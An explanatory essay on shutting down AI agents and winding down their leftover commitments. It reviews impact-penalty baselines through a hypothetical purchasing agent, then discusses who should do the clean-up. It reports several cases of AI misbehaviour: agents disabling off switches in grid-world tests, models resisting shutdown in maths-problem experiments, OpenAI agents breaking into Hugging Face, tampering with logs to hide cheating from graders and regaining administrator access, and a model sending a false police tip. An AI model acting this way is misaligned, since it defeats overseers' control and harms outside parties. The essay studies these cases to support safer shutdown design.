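Rewarding an agent for pressing the off button gives it no reason to block the storeroom manager's order or prevent a restart. But the agent may learn to value pressing the button more than shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI that disables the button so that it can press it without switching off. Conitzer points out that if pressing the button didn't stop the AI, it might gather resources to make sure the press had registered, or press again and again. Rewarding the shutdown itself brings back the risk that the agent will find a destructive way to shut down. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down.

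The owner could extend this to leftovers by rewarding a short list of acts. The agent would send one cancellation to each supplier on its list of commitments, send the landlord a notice, save its records and then press the button. It would have no reason to lie about bankruptcy, since its score wouldn't depend on the supplier's answer. But it would also lose nothing by sending the cancellation to an address that no longer worked, so somebody at the firm would have to phone the supplier to check.

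## Inaction as the reference point for measuring impact

With each of these remedies, the designer still has to decide what to compare the agent's effects with. The twenty pallets still to come are a large effect compared with a firm whose agent never ordered anything, but no effect compared with what was already going to happen when the owner sent the stop signal.

Researchers call this reference point a baseline, and an impact measure is a penalty on how far an agent's actions move the world away from it. Most work on impact measures concerns agents that are still doing a task, and aims to prevent needless damage without having to list everything the agent might damage. The same penalty could also serve as a shutdown utility function, because an agent that minimises its impact might shut down harmlessly, but its actual behaviour would depend on the baseline.

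### Task reward minus a penalty

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a vase and an omelette to explain the purpose of measuring impact. An agent that has to cross a room quickly will break a vase standing on the shortest path, because nothing in its task mentions vases. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is avoidable, and a ban on irreversible changes would also rule out making the omelette.

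Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, therefore use a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. At each step the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is the agent's action and r is the reward for its task. The state s′ is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. Walking around the vase takes a little more time, which matters less than the penalty for breaking it. The reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for the eggs.

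Suppose the purchasing agent's standing order has a task reward of 40, and each of the 30 pallets counts as a deviation of 1. With β = 1 the order scores 40 − 30 = 10, so the agent places it. With β = 1.5 it scores 40 − 45 = −5, so the agent doesn't. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the usual way of choosing β, which is to start high and lower it until the agent does what its designer wants. It warns that one reduction may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

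After the stop signal, this balance disappears. If U_S consists only of the penalty, β doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it multiplies every score by the same amount. The agent chooses whatever brings the world closest to the baseline.

### Four baselines

Three of the four common baselines need a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues use an action with the same effect as the agent being off for one step, which amounts to halting in place for that long. If T(s) is the state that follows s when the agent does nothing for one step, and Tᵏ(s) is the state after k such steps, the baselines are:

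- Starting state: s′_t = s₀, the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction: s′_t = Tᵗ(s₀), the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- Stepwise inaction: s′_t = T(s_{t−1}), the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.
- Future inaction: s′_{t+k} = Tᵏ(s_t), the world as it will be k steps from now if the agent does nothing more.

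The first three appear in the DeepMind paper, and *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses the fourth. If outcomes are partly random, each formula that uses T gives a probability distribution over states.

"Nothing since it began" can mean an agent that somebody installed and that then sat idle, or an agent that nobody ever installed. Lindner and colleagues point out that these can differ, because an agent's mere presence may influence what people do. The firm's owner may have stopped ordering goods herself because she had a purchasing agent. If so, the firm would have had no pallets if the agent had sat idle, but she might have ordered 15 if she had never had an agent.

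In its simplest form, stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika on LessWrong, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. When the vase hits the ground, the agent's latest action makes no difference, so there is nothing to penalise. Similarly, with the standing order, nothing arrives when the agent sends the email, and from then on a pallet comes every day whether the agent acts or not.

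The remedy is an inaction rollout, a projection of how the world would develop if the agent did nothing from a given moment on. The agent compares two rollouts, one starting after its action and one starting from the state in which it did nothing instead. When the agent places the order, the first rollout has 30 pallets on day 30 and the second has none, so the agent receives the penalty for all 30 at that point. With rollouts, stepwise inaction is almost the same as future inaction, since both compare taking one action and then doing nothing with doing nothing at all.

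A rollout also has to extend far enough into the future. Some versions compare the two projections at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every future step and give each step less weight than the one before. If the weight falls by a tenth each day, everything after the first 30 days gets about 4% of the total weight, so the penalty for signing a one-year lease would mostly reflect its first month.

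### Measuring the deviation

Counting pallets works for a standing order but not for a broken vase or a lost customer record, so researchers have looked for general measures of deviation. The simplest is unreachability, which is based on how hard it would be to reach the baseline from the current state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to avoid breaking more.

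Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts how many options the agent has lost:

d(s_t; s′_t) = the average over all states s of max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can reach state y from state x. It is 1 if the world is already in y, lower the longer the agent would need to get there, and 0 if the agent can't. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility, which replaces the states with a set of other goals and averages the size of the change in the agent's ability to achieve each one, counting gains as well as losses.

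Neither measure distinguishes the changes people mind from those they don't. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent running a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces more waste that is harmless, and no value of β corrects this. Commenting on Krakovna's post, Koen Holtman, who simulated the car factory, doubted that counting lost options could reflect how differently people value a human, a pigeon and a cat. Krakovna replied that impact measures probably couldn't avoid needing some knowledge of what people value, though an agent might learn part of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

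### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who will eat it. The agent gets its reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In the other, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it falls off the end, and the agent gets its reward for taking the vase off the belt.

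They tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that did best on a score the agent couldn't see. They then averaged the results over 20 runs. The unsafe behaviour scores 0 and the desired behaviour scores 1.

| Baseline | Does it leave the sushi alone? | Does it leave the vase off the belt? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Only with unreachability | Yes, with every measure |
| Inaction | Yes, with every measure | With 2 of 8 versions of the measures, and sometimes with a third |
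| Stepwise inaction | Yes, with every measure | Yes, with every measure |

With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the sushi away from the customer. It did this because it couldn't restore the restaurant to its starting state once somebody had eaten the dish. Researchers call this interference. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time and scored 0.8, so the penalty caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. Unreachability avoided the problem only by accident, because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

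With the inaction baseline, the agent usually took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Undoing the results of one's own work merely to return the world to a baseline is called offsetting. The two versions of the penalty that reliably avoided offsetting apply only to irreversible changes, so they do not penalise taking the vase off the belt, which is reversible.

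Stepwise inaction passed both tests because it penalises each change once, when the agent makes it, so putting the vase back would not reduce the penalty. But the tests used tiny worlds in which the agent could predict perfectly what would happen if it did nothing, and the researchers tuned β using a score that a designer would rarely have in practice. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, as they were in the car factory.

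A third test let the agent disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch whenever its impact measure counted only lost options or abilities, but not when the measure also counted gains. Disabling the switch presumably gives the agent more options, which a measure of losses alone doesn't count. But a measure that counts gains also penalises useful changes. Krakovna and colleagues had no result for stepwise inaction in this test because their method of calculating rollouts didn't work there.

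### The standing order on day 10

The purchasing agent's standing order shows what these baselines would mean after a stop signal. The figures are made up for this example. Suppose the deviation is the difference in the firm's stock of pallets on day 30, that nobody uses any pallets in the meantime, and that returning goods adds 3 for the disruption. The agent can leave the order running, cancel the twenty pallets still to come, or cancel them and return the ten that have arrived.

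| Baseline | Pallets on day 30 in the baseline | Leave the order on | Cancel | Cancel and return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never acted | 0 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| No further action from the stop | 30 | 0 | 20 | 33 |
| The stock as it stood at the stop | 10 | 20 | 0 | 13 |

Because the lowest score is best, the agent should shut down differently under each baseline. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, T³⁰(s₀), it should undo its work. If the baseline is no further action, T²⁰(s₁₀), it should halt in place. If the baseline is the stock as it stood on day 10, s₁₀, it should cancel. The choice of baseline therefore settles what the owner's instruction means, even though each one sounds like a neutral definition of "no impact".

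The 3 for disruption affects only the first result, where undoing scores better than cancelling as long as the disruption counts for less than 10. If the supplier accepts only eight of the ten pallets, undoing scores 2 + 3 = 5 and is still the best choice. Under the other two baselines, the best option scores 0 and involves no returns, so the size of the disruption doesn't matter.

Returning the pallets is right if the owner regrets the purchase. If the firm needs them, returning them is like putting the vase back on the belt. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent with the inaction baseline would reverse its earlier actions without considering the harm this might do. They add that the danger grows with time, because other people may have made decisions that depend on what the agent changed. The score of 3 includes the disruption to the firm but not the materials the supplier has already bought.

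Using the stock at the stop as the baseline has the same weakness as using the starting state in the sushi restaurant. If the storeroom manager orders twenty pallets after the agent has cancelled the rest, the agent's score rises from 0 to 20, so it again has a reason to block his order. If the baseline were instead what would happen if the agent took no further action, his order would arrive in both the baseline and the actual world, and the agent would have no reason to interfere.

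Using the current state of the world as the baseline causes another problem if the measure concerns the agent's own abilities. Commenting on Vika's post, Turner said he liked this baseline but thought it would give an agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown. A running agent's current state includes the ability to keep running, so letting somebody turn it off would be a large deviation. Counting pallets avoids this problem because turning the agent off doesn't change the number of pallets.

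Winding down is not the best option under any of the three baselines. Suppose the firm wants five more pallets while staff look for another supplier, so that it ends up with 15. Winding down then scores 15, 15 and 5 under the three baselines, and another option scores better under each one.

The answer can also depend on what the owner would have done without the agent. Suppose she would have ordered 15 pallets herself. Compared with that outcome, leaving the order on scores 15, cancelling it scores 5, and cancelling it and returning everything scores 18, so the agent should now cancel instead of undoing all its work. The owner may not know what she would have done, and this becomes harder to determine the longer the agent has been running.

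### When doing nothing is dangerous

Using inaction as the baseline assumes that stopping always leads to a safe state. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent driving the car wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Naiff and Goel extend the objection to any task that requires a series of actions and would be harmful to interrupt.

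The purchasing agent's database move is such a task. If the agent does nothing more after the stop signal, the new system will still lack records for 4,000 customers, some of whom have allergies. That outcome is the baseline, so leaving the records split between two systems scores 0. Copying the remaining records is a deviation of 4,000 records, and sending staff back to the old system is also a deviation. The penalty therefore discourages the work that would make the firm safe.

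Using inaction from the start as the baseline doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent had done nothing, the car would have crashed. Similarly, if the purchasing agent took over from an employee who had cancelled the firm's packaging contract that morning, doing nothing would have left the firm with no packaging.

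Rollouts have a related problem because they assume that the agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues compare this to an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing. They suggest that rollouts follow the agent's own plan instead, which would more fairly represent an agent that is going to finish its work.

Assuming that the agent stops after each action is useful for shutdown, because that is what the agent would do if the stop signal arrived then. Suppose the purchasing agent is replacing the firm's packaging supplier. The rollout shows a firm with no packaging if the agent cancels the old contract first, and a firm with two suppliers if it signs the new one first. A measure that counts the packaging the firm can't get would penalise cancelling first much more, so the agent would sign first and could be safely interrupted between the two steps. A rollout that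 followed the agent's own plan would end with one supplier in either order, so the measure would not distinguish them.

If the agent measured impact only by the change in the number of suppliers, up or down, both orders would differ from the firm's usual one supplier by 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the safer order. Counting only losses would solve this, but in the off-switch test the agent disabled the switch with the measures that counted only losses, and not with the others.

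### Effects that become part of the baseline

Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting by treating everything the agent has already done as part of the baseline. The agent then has no reason to clean up, even with rollouts. Vika describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, it would stay open if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to close it when it leaves. Lindner and colleagues add that the wind might then blow over a vase inside. The agent receives the same penalty for this when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

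In a more serious example, an agent is driving along a straight road while a pedestrian crosses at a red light. If the agent accelerates, the car hits the pedestrian in the rollout, so the agent receives the penalty then. The reward for arriving may still make accelerating worthwhile. A second later, the car would hit the pedestrian even if the agent did nothing, so driving on carries no penalty and braking probably does.

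The standing order gives the agent the same incentives. Placing the order on day 1 brings a penalty of 30, because the rollout shows 30 pallets. Cancelling on day 10 changes the rollout from 30 pallets to 10, which adds a penalty of 20. The total penalty is therefore 50 if the agent cancels the order and 30 if it doesn't. If the measure ignored reductions in stock, cancelling would add no penalty, but it wouldn't remove any of the original 30 either. The penalty may still be useful on day 1, when it can deter the agent from making a commitment it doesn't need, but it gives the agent no reason to cancel on day 10, when the owner wants the order gone.

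*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it avoids penalising a single action several times and never penalises inaction. The second property suits an agent learning a task, but it means that an agent told to shut down is never penalised for leaving all its persistent effects in place.

Vika argues that the original inaction baseline is better because it allows offsetting, which is sometimes desirable, as with the door. The task reward would then have to protect the results that people want. In the vase example, the agent would receive a reward at every step when the vase was intact, so it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

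Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore harmful consequences of the finished task. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that goes on collecting rewards after finishing its task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Separately, a U_S made up only of the penalty contains no task reward, so after the stop signal nothing would protect the pallets the firm wants to keep.

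When designers can't change the reward, Vika suggests resetting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward for its task. After the agent takes the vase off the belt, the baseline is a world in which the vase stays off. This works less well for a process that is still running. If the purchasing agent received a reward for each delivery, the baseline would reset on day 10, when doing nothing leads to 30 pallets. The penalty would then discourage the agent from returning the ten pallets the firm has, but also from cancelling the other twenty, which the firm may not want.

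An agent with an impact penalty can be inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. It might do this by starting something that it can't stop, which would itself be a persistent effect. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, concludes that the inconsistency comes from a calculation inside the penalty, not from resetting the baseline at every step. In measures such as attainable utility, this calculation estimates how well the agent could do if it pursued some other goal as well as possible.

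### Delegates and the baseline

Delegated work can escape a stepwise penalty completely. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a second purchasing program and then does nothing from then on. Its latest action is the same as doing nothing, so without rollouts the deviation is zero, however much the second program buys. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes this failure and contrasts it with the inaction baseline, which compares the actual world with one where the agent never acted. The second program doesn't exist in that world, so everything it buys still counts as impact.

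This also requires measuring changes in the world, not in the agent's own abilities. The "twenty billion questions" approach, for example, compares a huge number of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. A count of pallets is a much smaller measure of this kind. Naiff and Goel explain that if the measure instead limits how much the agent's own power may grow, the agent can avoid the limit by giving the power to a sub-agent.

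Commenters on the post disagreed about how far rollouts solve the problem. One argued that a rollout from the moment the agent creates its sub-agent includes what the sub-agent will do, so the designer can choose a measure that detects it. The reply was that even then the agent receives the penalty only once, and a carefully built sub-agent might incur a smaller penalty than any useful action the agent could take itself. An agent driving on a winding road has a particular reason to build a sub-agent. A stepwise penalty with rollouts can penalise the agent for every turn of the wheel that delays a crash, and handing over the driving would replace those repeated penalties with one.

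The problem is worse after a stop signal if the baseline is the agent taking no further action from that point. The baseline then includes both the freight research and the second purchasing program, so the agent scores 0 if it leaves them running and deviates if it calls them off. Designers who want delegates to stop therefore can't use this baseline unless U_S contains a separate instruction to call them off.

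### References other than inaction

Some recent work compares an agent's actions with a chosen alternative instead of with doing nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm from each outcome. It measures harm relative to a reference action, which designers can specify or take from an existing policy. In medicine, the reference for surgery might be a less invasive treatment, because leaving a patient untreated is often unrealistic or unsafe.

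Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies a similar idea to orders, payments and other actions that affect the outside world. Before each action, the system calculates

toll = risk of loss after the action − risk of loss after its safe default.

The safe default is the version of the action that serves the same intent while committing the firm to as little as possible. The agent would save a draft of an email, prepare an invoice payment for approval, or draft the lease for the owner to sign. If an action would exceed the agent's budget for tolls, the system blocks it, replaces it with the safe default or asks a person. The contract fixes each default in advance so that the agent's operator can't later pick one that makes the toll look small.

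The toll avoids one fault of stepwise inaction. An action that reduces risk has a negative toll, which the system treats as zero, so cancelling an unwanted standing order would usually incur no toll. But cancelling would bring no benefit either, so the toll wouldn't make an agent do it. Chen's working paper proves properties of the toll and leaves experiments to a companion paper. Somebody must also write a safe default for every kind of action, and if nobody approves a draft cancellation, the pallets keep coming.

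Another option keeps "no agent" as the reference but compares value instead of distance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines baseline value as what people would get, by their own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful. To measure how harmful, the paper adds a second reference, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the firm would be worth 100 to its owner without an agent, 0 in a world unrelated to her preferences and 90 with the agent, the agent has caused a tenth of the possible loss between the two references.

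This approach doesn't penalise an agent for leaving something useful behind. If the owner wants the warehouse, the lease raises the value of the outcome, whereas under a count of deviations it can only add to the penalty. But the calculation requires her true preferences, as do Carey and Everitt's conditions. Marklund and colleagues represent the designer's uncertainty about those preferences with probabilities. They offer the definition as a tool for analysing the risk of catastrophe, and a purchasing agent can't use it to decide which pallets to send back.

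For winding down, the most natural reference may be a plan that the owner has approved. If she plans to take five more pallets and then stop, the baseline for day 30 is 15 pallets. Following the plan scores 0, cancelling at once scores 5, leaving the order on scores 15, and returning everything scores 18. The outcome she wants now has the lowest score, but only because she has already decided what should happen to the order. She would also have to decide what should happen to the lease, the script and the customer records.

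## Who carries out the winding down

A plan that the owner has approved still needs somebody to carry it out. The purchasing agent is the obvious candidate, since it placed the orders, signed the lease and already has the passwords. But there is an argument for giving the job to almost anyone else:

1. People often stop an agent because they doubt its judgement or its aims.
2. Winding down takes judgement, for example about which contracts to keep, and access to the accounts that can end them.
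3. People shouldn't leave judgement and access with an agent while they doubt how it will use them.
4. So after a stop of this kind, someone else should wind down what the agent started.

While investigating how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. The attempts it observed did not change the logs that its graders and monitors read, and it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. But an agent that behaves this way could use a clean-up to remove the evidence against it.

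An honest agent can also be the wrong choice, for example if it has misread the suppliers' prices.

### Replies to the argument

Many stops involve no suspicion of the agent. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* notes that companies retire agents because a better one has come along. An owner who is only replacing her purchasing agent with a newer one has little reason to stop the old one from cancelling its own orders. The argument therefore applies only to stops ordered out of suspicion, but when a monitor sends the stop signal, nobody may know yet whether the suspicion is justified.

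The agent may also be the only source of information about what it started. Suppose it promised the landlord in a chat message that the firm would repaint the warehouse. The owner could find out about the promise without restoring the agent's access, by restarting a copy with no tools and asking it what it had agreed to. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a security executive, advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and not as evidence. The owner could confirm a promise the agent mentioned by phoning the landlord. To find one it left out, she would need records the agent didn't write, such as the landlord's messages or the firm's bank statements.

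Delay can do more harm than a mistake, as it would with the missing allergy records or a packaging shortage. But only a few of the agent's unfinished jobs are this urgent, and the owner can identify most of those in advance.

The last reply is that a fixed routine needs little judgement when it runs. If somebody has already written and tested a program that sends staff back to the old database, it hardly matters who starts it. This is true, but someone other than the agent still had to use judgement when writing the program, before the stop. The reply therefore supports the argument's conclusion.

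When people stop an agent because they doubt it, the agent shouldn't decide what happens to its commitments. People can still use what it tells them, as long as they check it.

### Four arrangements on day 10

The purchasing agent, a prewritten routine, a second AI system or the firm's staff could each wind down the work.

| Who does it | What they need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Continued access and a deadline | It repeats or hides the fault that led to the stop |
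| A prewritten routine | A current list of commitments and its own login | It misses whatever nobody foresaw |
| A second AI system | The same list, narrow access and a different model | It makes the same mistakes, or creates new commitments |
| People working from a log | Complete records that the agent couldn't change | They are too slow, or the log has gaps |

#### The agent

After a routine stop, the agent could probably wind down its own work fastest. It could cancel the twenty pallets, finish copying the customer records and hand the lease to a member of staff within a few hours. But the owner can't revoke its credentials until it finishes.

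The owner can reduce this risk by making the credentials easier to separate. Shanti Greene, of the AI company AnswerRocket, told IT Brew that he uses a program that grants an agent access on demand without showing it the password or key. With a similar program, the owner could withdraw the agent's access to the supplier's ordering system but let it keep working on the database.

#### A prewritten routine

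A routine could switch staff back to the old database, turn off the nightly script, send a cancellation to every supplier on the list and email the owner about everything else. It would work at any hour, and the firm could test it beforehand. But it would cancel orders the firm wanted, and it couldn't negotiate with the landlord. If the list of commitments didn't include the freight research, the routine would leave it running.

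Most of the work is preparation. In slides for a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Robert Saul, who manages Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises organisations to catalogue the keys, accounts and delegation tokens (credentials that let one program act for another) that an AI system uses (Saul, 2026). He then advises them to write a decision tree covering what they can isolate without breaking normal operations, and the consequences of doing nothing. The firm would first need to check whether any staff log in through the agent's account. If they do, the routine has to give them their own logins before it revokes the agent's.

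#### A second AI system

Another AI system could read ten days of records in minutes and, unlike a routine, deal with a commitment nobody had listed. But if it uses the same model as the purchasing agent, it may misread the same price list. Using a different model makes this less likely.

The second system also creates persistent effects. If it signs a new packaging contract, someone may later have to wind that down. The owner could let it cancel orders but not place them, which would limit the damage but also prevent it from solving a packaging shortage. Someone other than an AI agent eventually has to take responsibility, or each agent that cleans up will need another to clean up after it.

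#### People working from a log

Staff can negotiate, notice that an order is still useful and answer for their decisions, but only if they can find the agent's commitments. In IT Brew, Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix recommends auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity and mapping who and what depends on it before retiring it.

When retiring an agent, the owner needs a list of all its commitments that are still in force, however old they are. An audit of the previous 60 days would cover everything a ten-day-old agent had done. But if the purchasing agent signed the one-year lease on day 8 and the owner retired the agent on day 120, that audit would miss the lease, which would have more than eight months left to run.

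Bourgault also advises deactivating an agent without fully removing it, and archiving its prompts and other settings in case the company needs it back. Will Pocknell, of the technology company Insight, describes a more thorough clean-up that removes an agent's artefacts almost as if it had never existed. After a suspicious stop, Bourgault's approach is safer because it preserves evidence.

Participants at the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This is a strong reason to automate the stop, but it matters less for the winding down, because once the agent has stopped, pallets arrive and rent comes due at a pace people can handle. The exceptions are scripts and delegates that keep acting at computer speed.

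The small firm would probably do best to have a tested routine make the database safe and turn off the script within minutes, and then have staff decide about the order and the lease. Staff would use the agent's own list as one source among several. A liquidator takes over a failed company's affairs in a similar way.

### Several kinds of stop for one agent

Most formal work treats shutdown as one behaviour that an agent either shows or doesn't. Thorstad instead requires an agent to shut down "in circumstances C when requested to do so", because different shutdown behaviours may be desirable in different circumstances. He replaces the shutdown button with a request, which people could make in any form. His paper covers only one set of circumstances, in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad.

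Who winds down the purchasing agent's work could also depend on the circumstances. The owner might have two commands. "Retire" would give the agent three hours to wind down its own work, and "halt" would remove its access at once and leave the winding down to the routine and the staff.

The operator has to specify in the command whether the agent should halt or wind down its own work, because the agent may not recognise its own faults. If a monitor sends the signal without knowing the cause, halting is the better default because it leaves the operator more options.

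If the agent scores better when it winds down its own work, having two commands gives it a reason to appear trustworthy and hide its mistakes, so that the owner chooses "retire" over "halt". Thorstad's conditions forbid the agent to prevent a shutdown request, but not to influence which kind it receives. The owner can weaken this incentive by making "halt" the usual command for an unplanned stop, whether or not she suspects a fault.

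Thorstad adapts Elliott Thornley's formulation but drops the requirement that an agent avoid causing a shutdown request. He thinks it may be right for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Similarly, the purchasing agent might report that it had misread the prices and ask the owner to halt it, which would help her choose the right command.

More commands could confuse people, as OpenAI's staff were confused in September about whether anyone should stop a run. But there is some evidence that detail helps the models. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of cases. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and found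 that the resistance disappeared when they explained that complying meant asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when they gave the reason for the shutdown, which was to replace the system with a more capable one. These were simple tests on models that have since been surpassed, but they suggest that the command should include the kind of stop and the reason for it.

### Cleaning up after the Hugging Face break-in

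The largest publicly known clean-up after AI agents followed the July break-in. Both companies relied mainly on people working from records, and their systems were far more complicated than a small firm's.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might have been involved.

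#### A clean-up that failed

OpenAI had already cleaned up once that month, after discovering on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal store of software packages. It took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running early on 6 July, and the security tests resumed on 7 July.

By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a message board in the rebuilt store, as they had in the old one. On 5 July, the people leading the incident response did not know that such a board existed or why it mattered. But the company's own on-call staff had connected suspicious activity to a message board on 27 June, and had advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

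#### What remained

On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents' computation would not have prevented this. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents also obtained access tokens on 9 July that were valid for one year, the same length as the purchasing agent's lease.

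This time the clean-up was much larger. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages. They wiped the machines they knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch. Later they removed the store from that research environment.

Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the incident. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI had missed it for six days, even with people across the company working on the response. A small firm with no list of its agents would probably miss more.

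#### How the companies checked

OpenAI and Hugging Face could each check the other's findings. OpenAI had preserved files from an outside account the agents had used, and it found Hugging Face credentials in them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and the same account had appeared in its own investigation. If OpenAI's staff had only deleted the files, the two companies might have taken longer to realise they were investigating the same incident.

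OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main conclusions, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the agents behaved. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face used outside forensic specialists, and that OpenAI later updated its description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services.

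Checks like these are better at confirming what investigators have found than at finding what they missed. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and nobody can be sure they understood them all. Rebuilding a system avoids part of this problem because it removes leftovers that nobody has identified. But OpenAI could rebuild only its own systems, and Hugging Face had to deal with its own.

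OpenAI has since said that it will specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. If the staff who receive a serious alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It has also built Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. These changes concern stopping and restarting more than dealing with what an agent has left behind.

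### The federal guide

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operators' controls. The document is called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* goes through the practices one by one. The steps that matter most for winding down are:

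- Preserve the model, its environment and its logs as far as the investigation needs them, including actions that the system rejected.
- Shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and investigate whether those agents were involved.
- Confirm key facts with people, and cross-check them using models from a different family.
- Revoke the credentials that the agent accessed, rebuild the affected systems and close any hidden routes back in.
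- Before restarting, test the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms.
- Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

None of these steps involves the agent in its own clean-up. The agencies also recommend a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The agencies suggest replaying the incident to see whether new controls would have caught it. This is worth doing, but it might not have helped OpenAI in early July. The agents got out of the rebuilt environment by a different route, so the new controls could have passed a replay of the first incident and given false reassurance. AI systems may also behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, according to NIST's workshop report as described in ExecutiveGov's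 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Recording the remaining risk is useful because nobody can prove that a clean-up is complete. For example, the purchasing agent's owner could write that she had checked the bank statements and every supplier the firm had paid, and that she accepted the risk that the agent had made a promise nobody recorded.

The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises this focus. About half of the roughly 30 incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing such an agent. According to the article, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that went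 undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

The criticism is partly fair. The agencies do tell operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't the final target, but that guidance doesn't cover what the recipients should do next. The author advises recipients to keep a list of agents and their owners, and to store records where the agents can't reach them.

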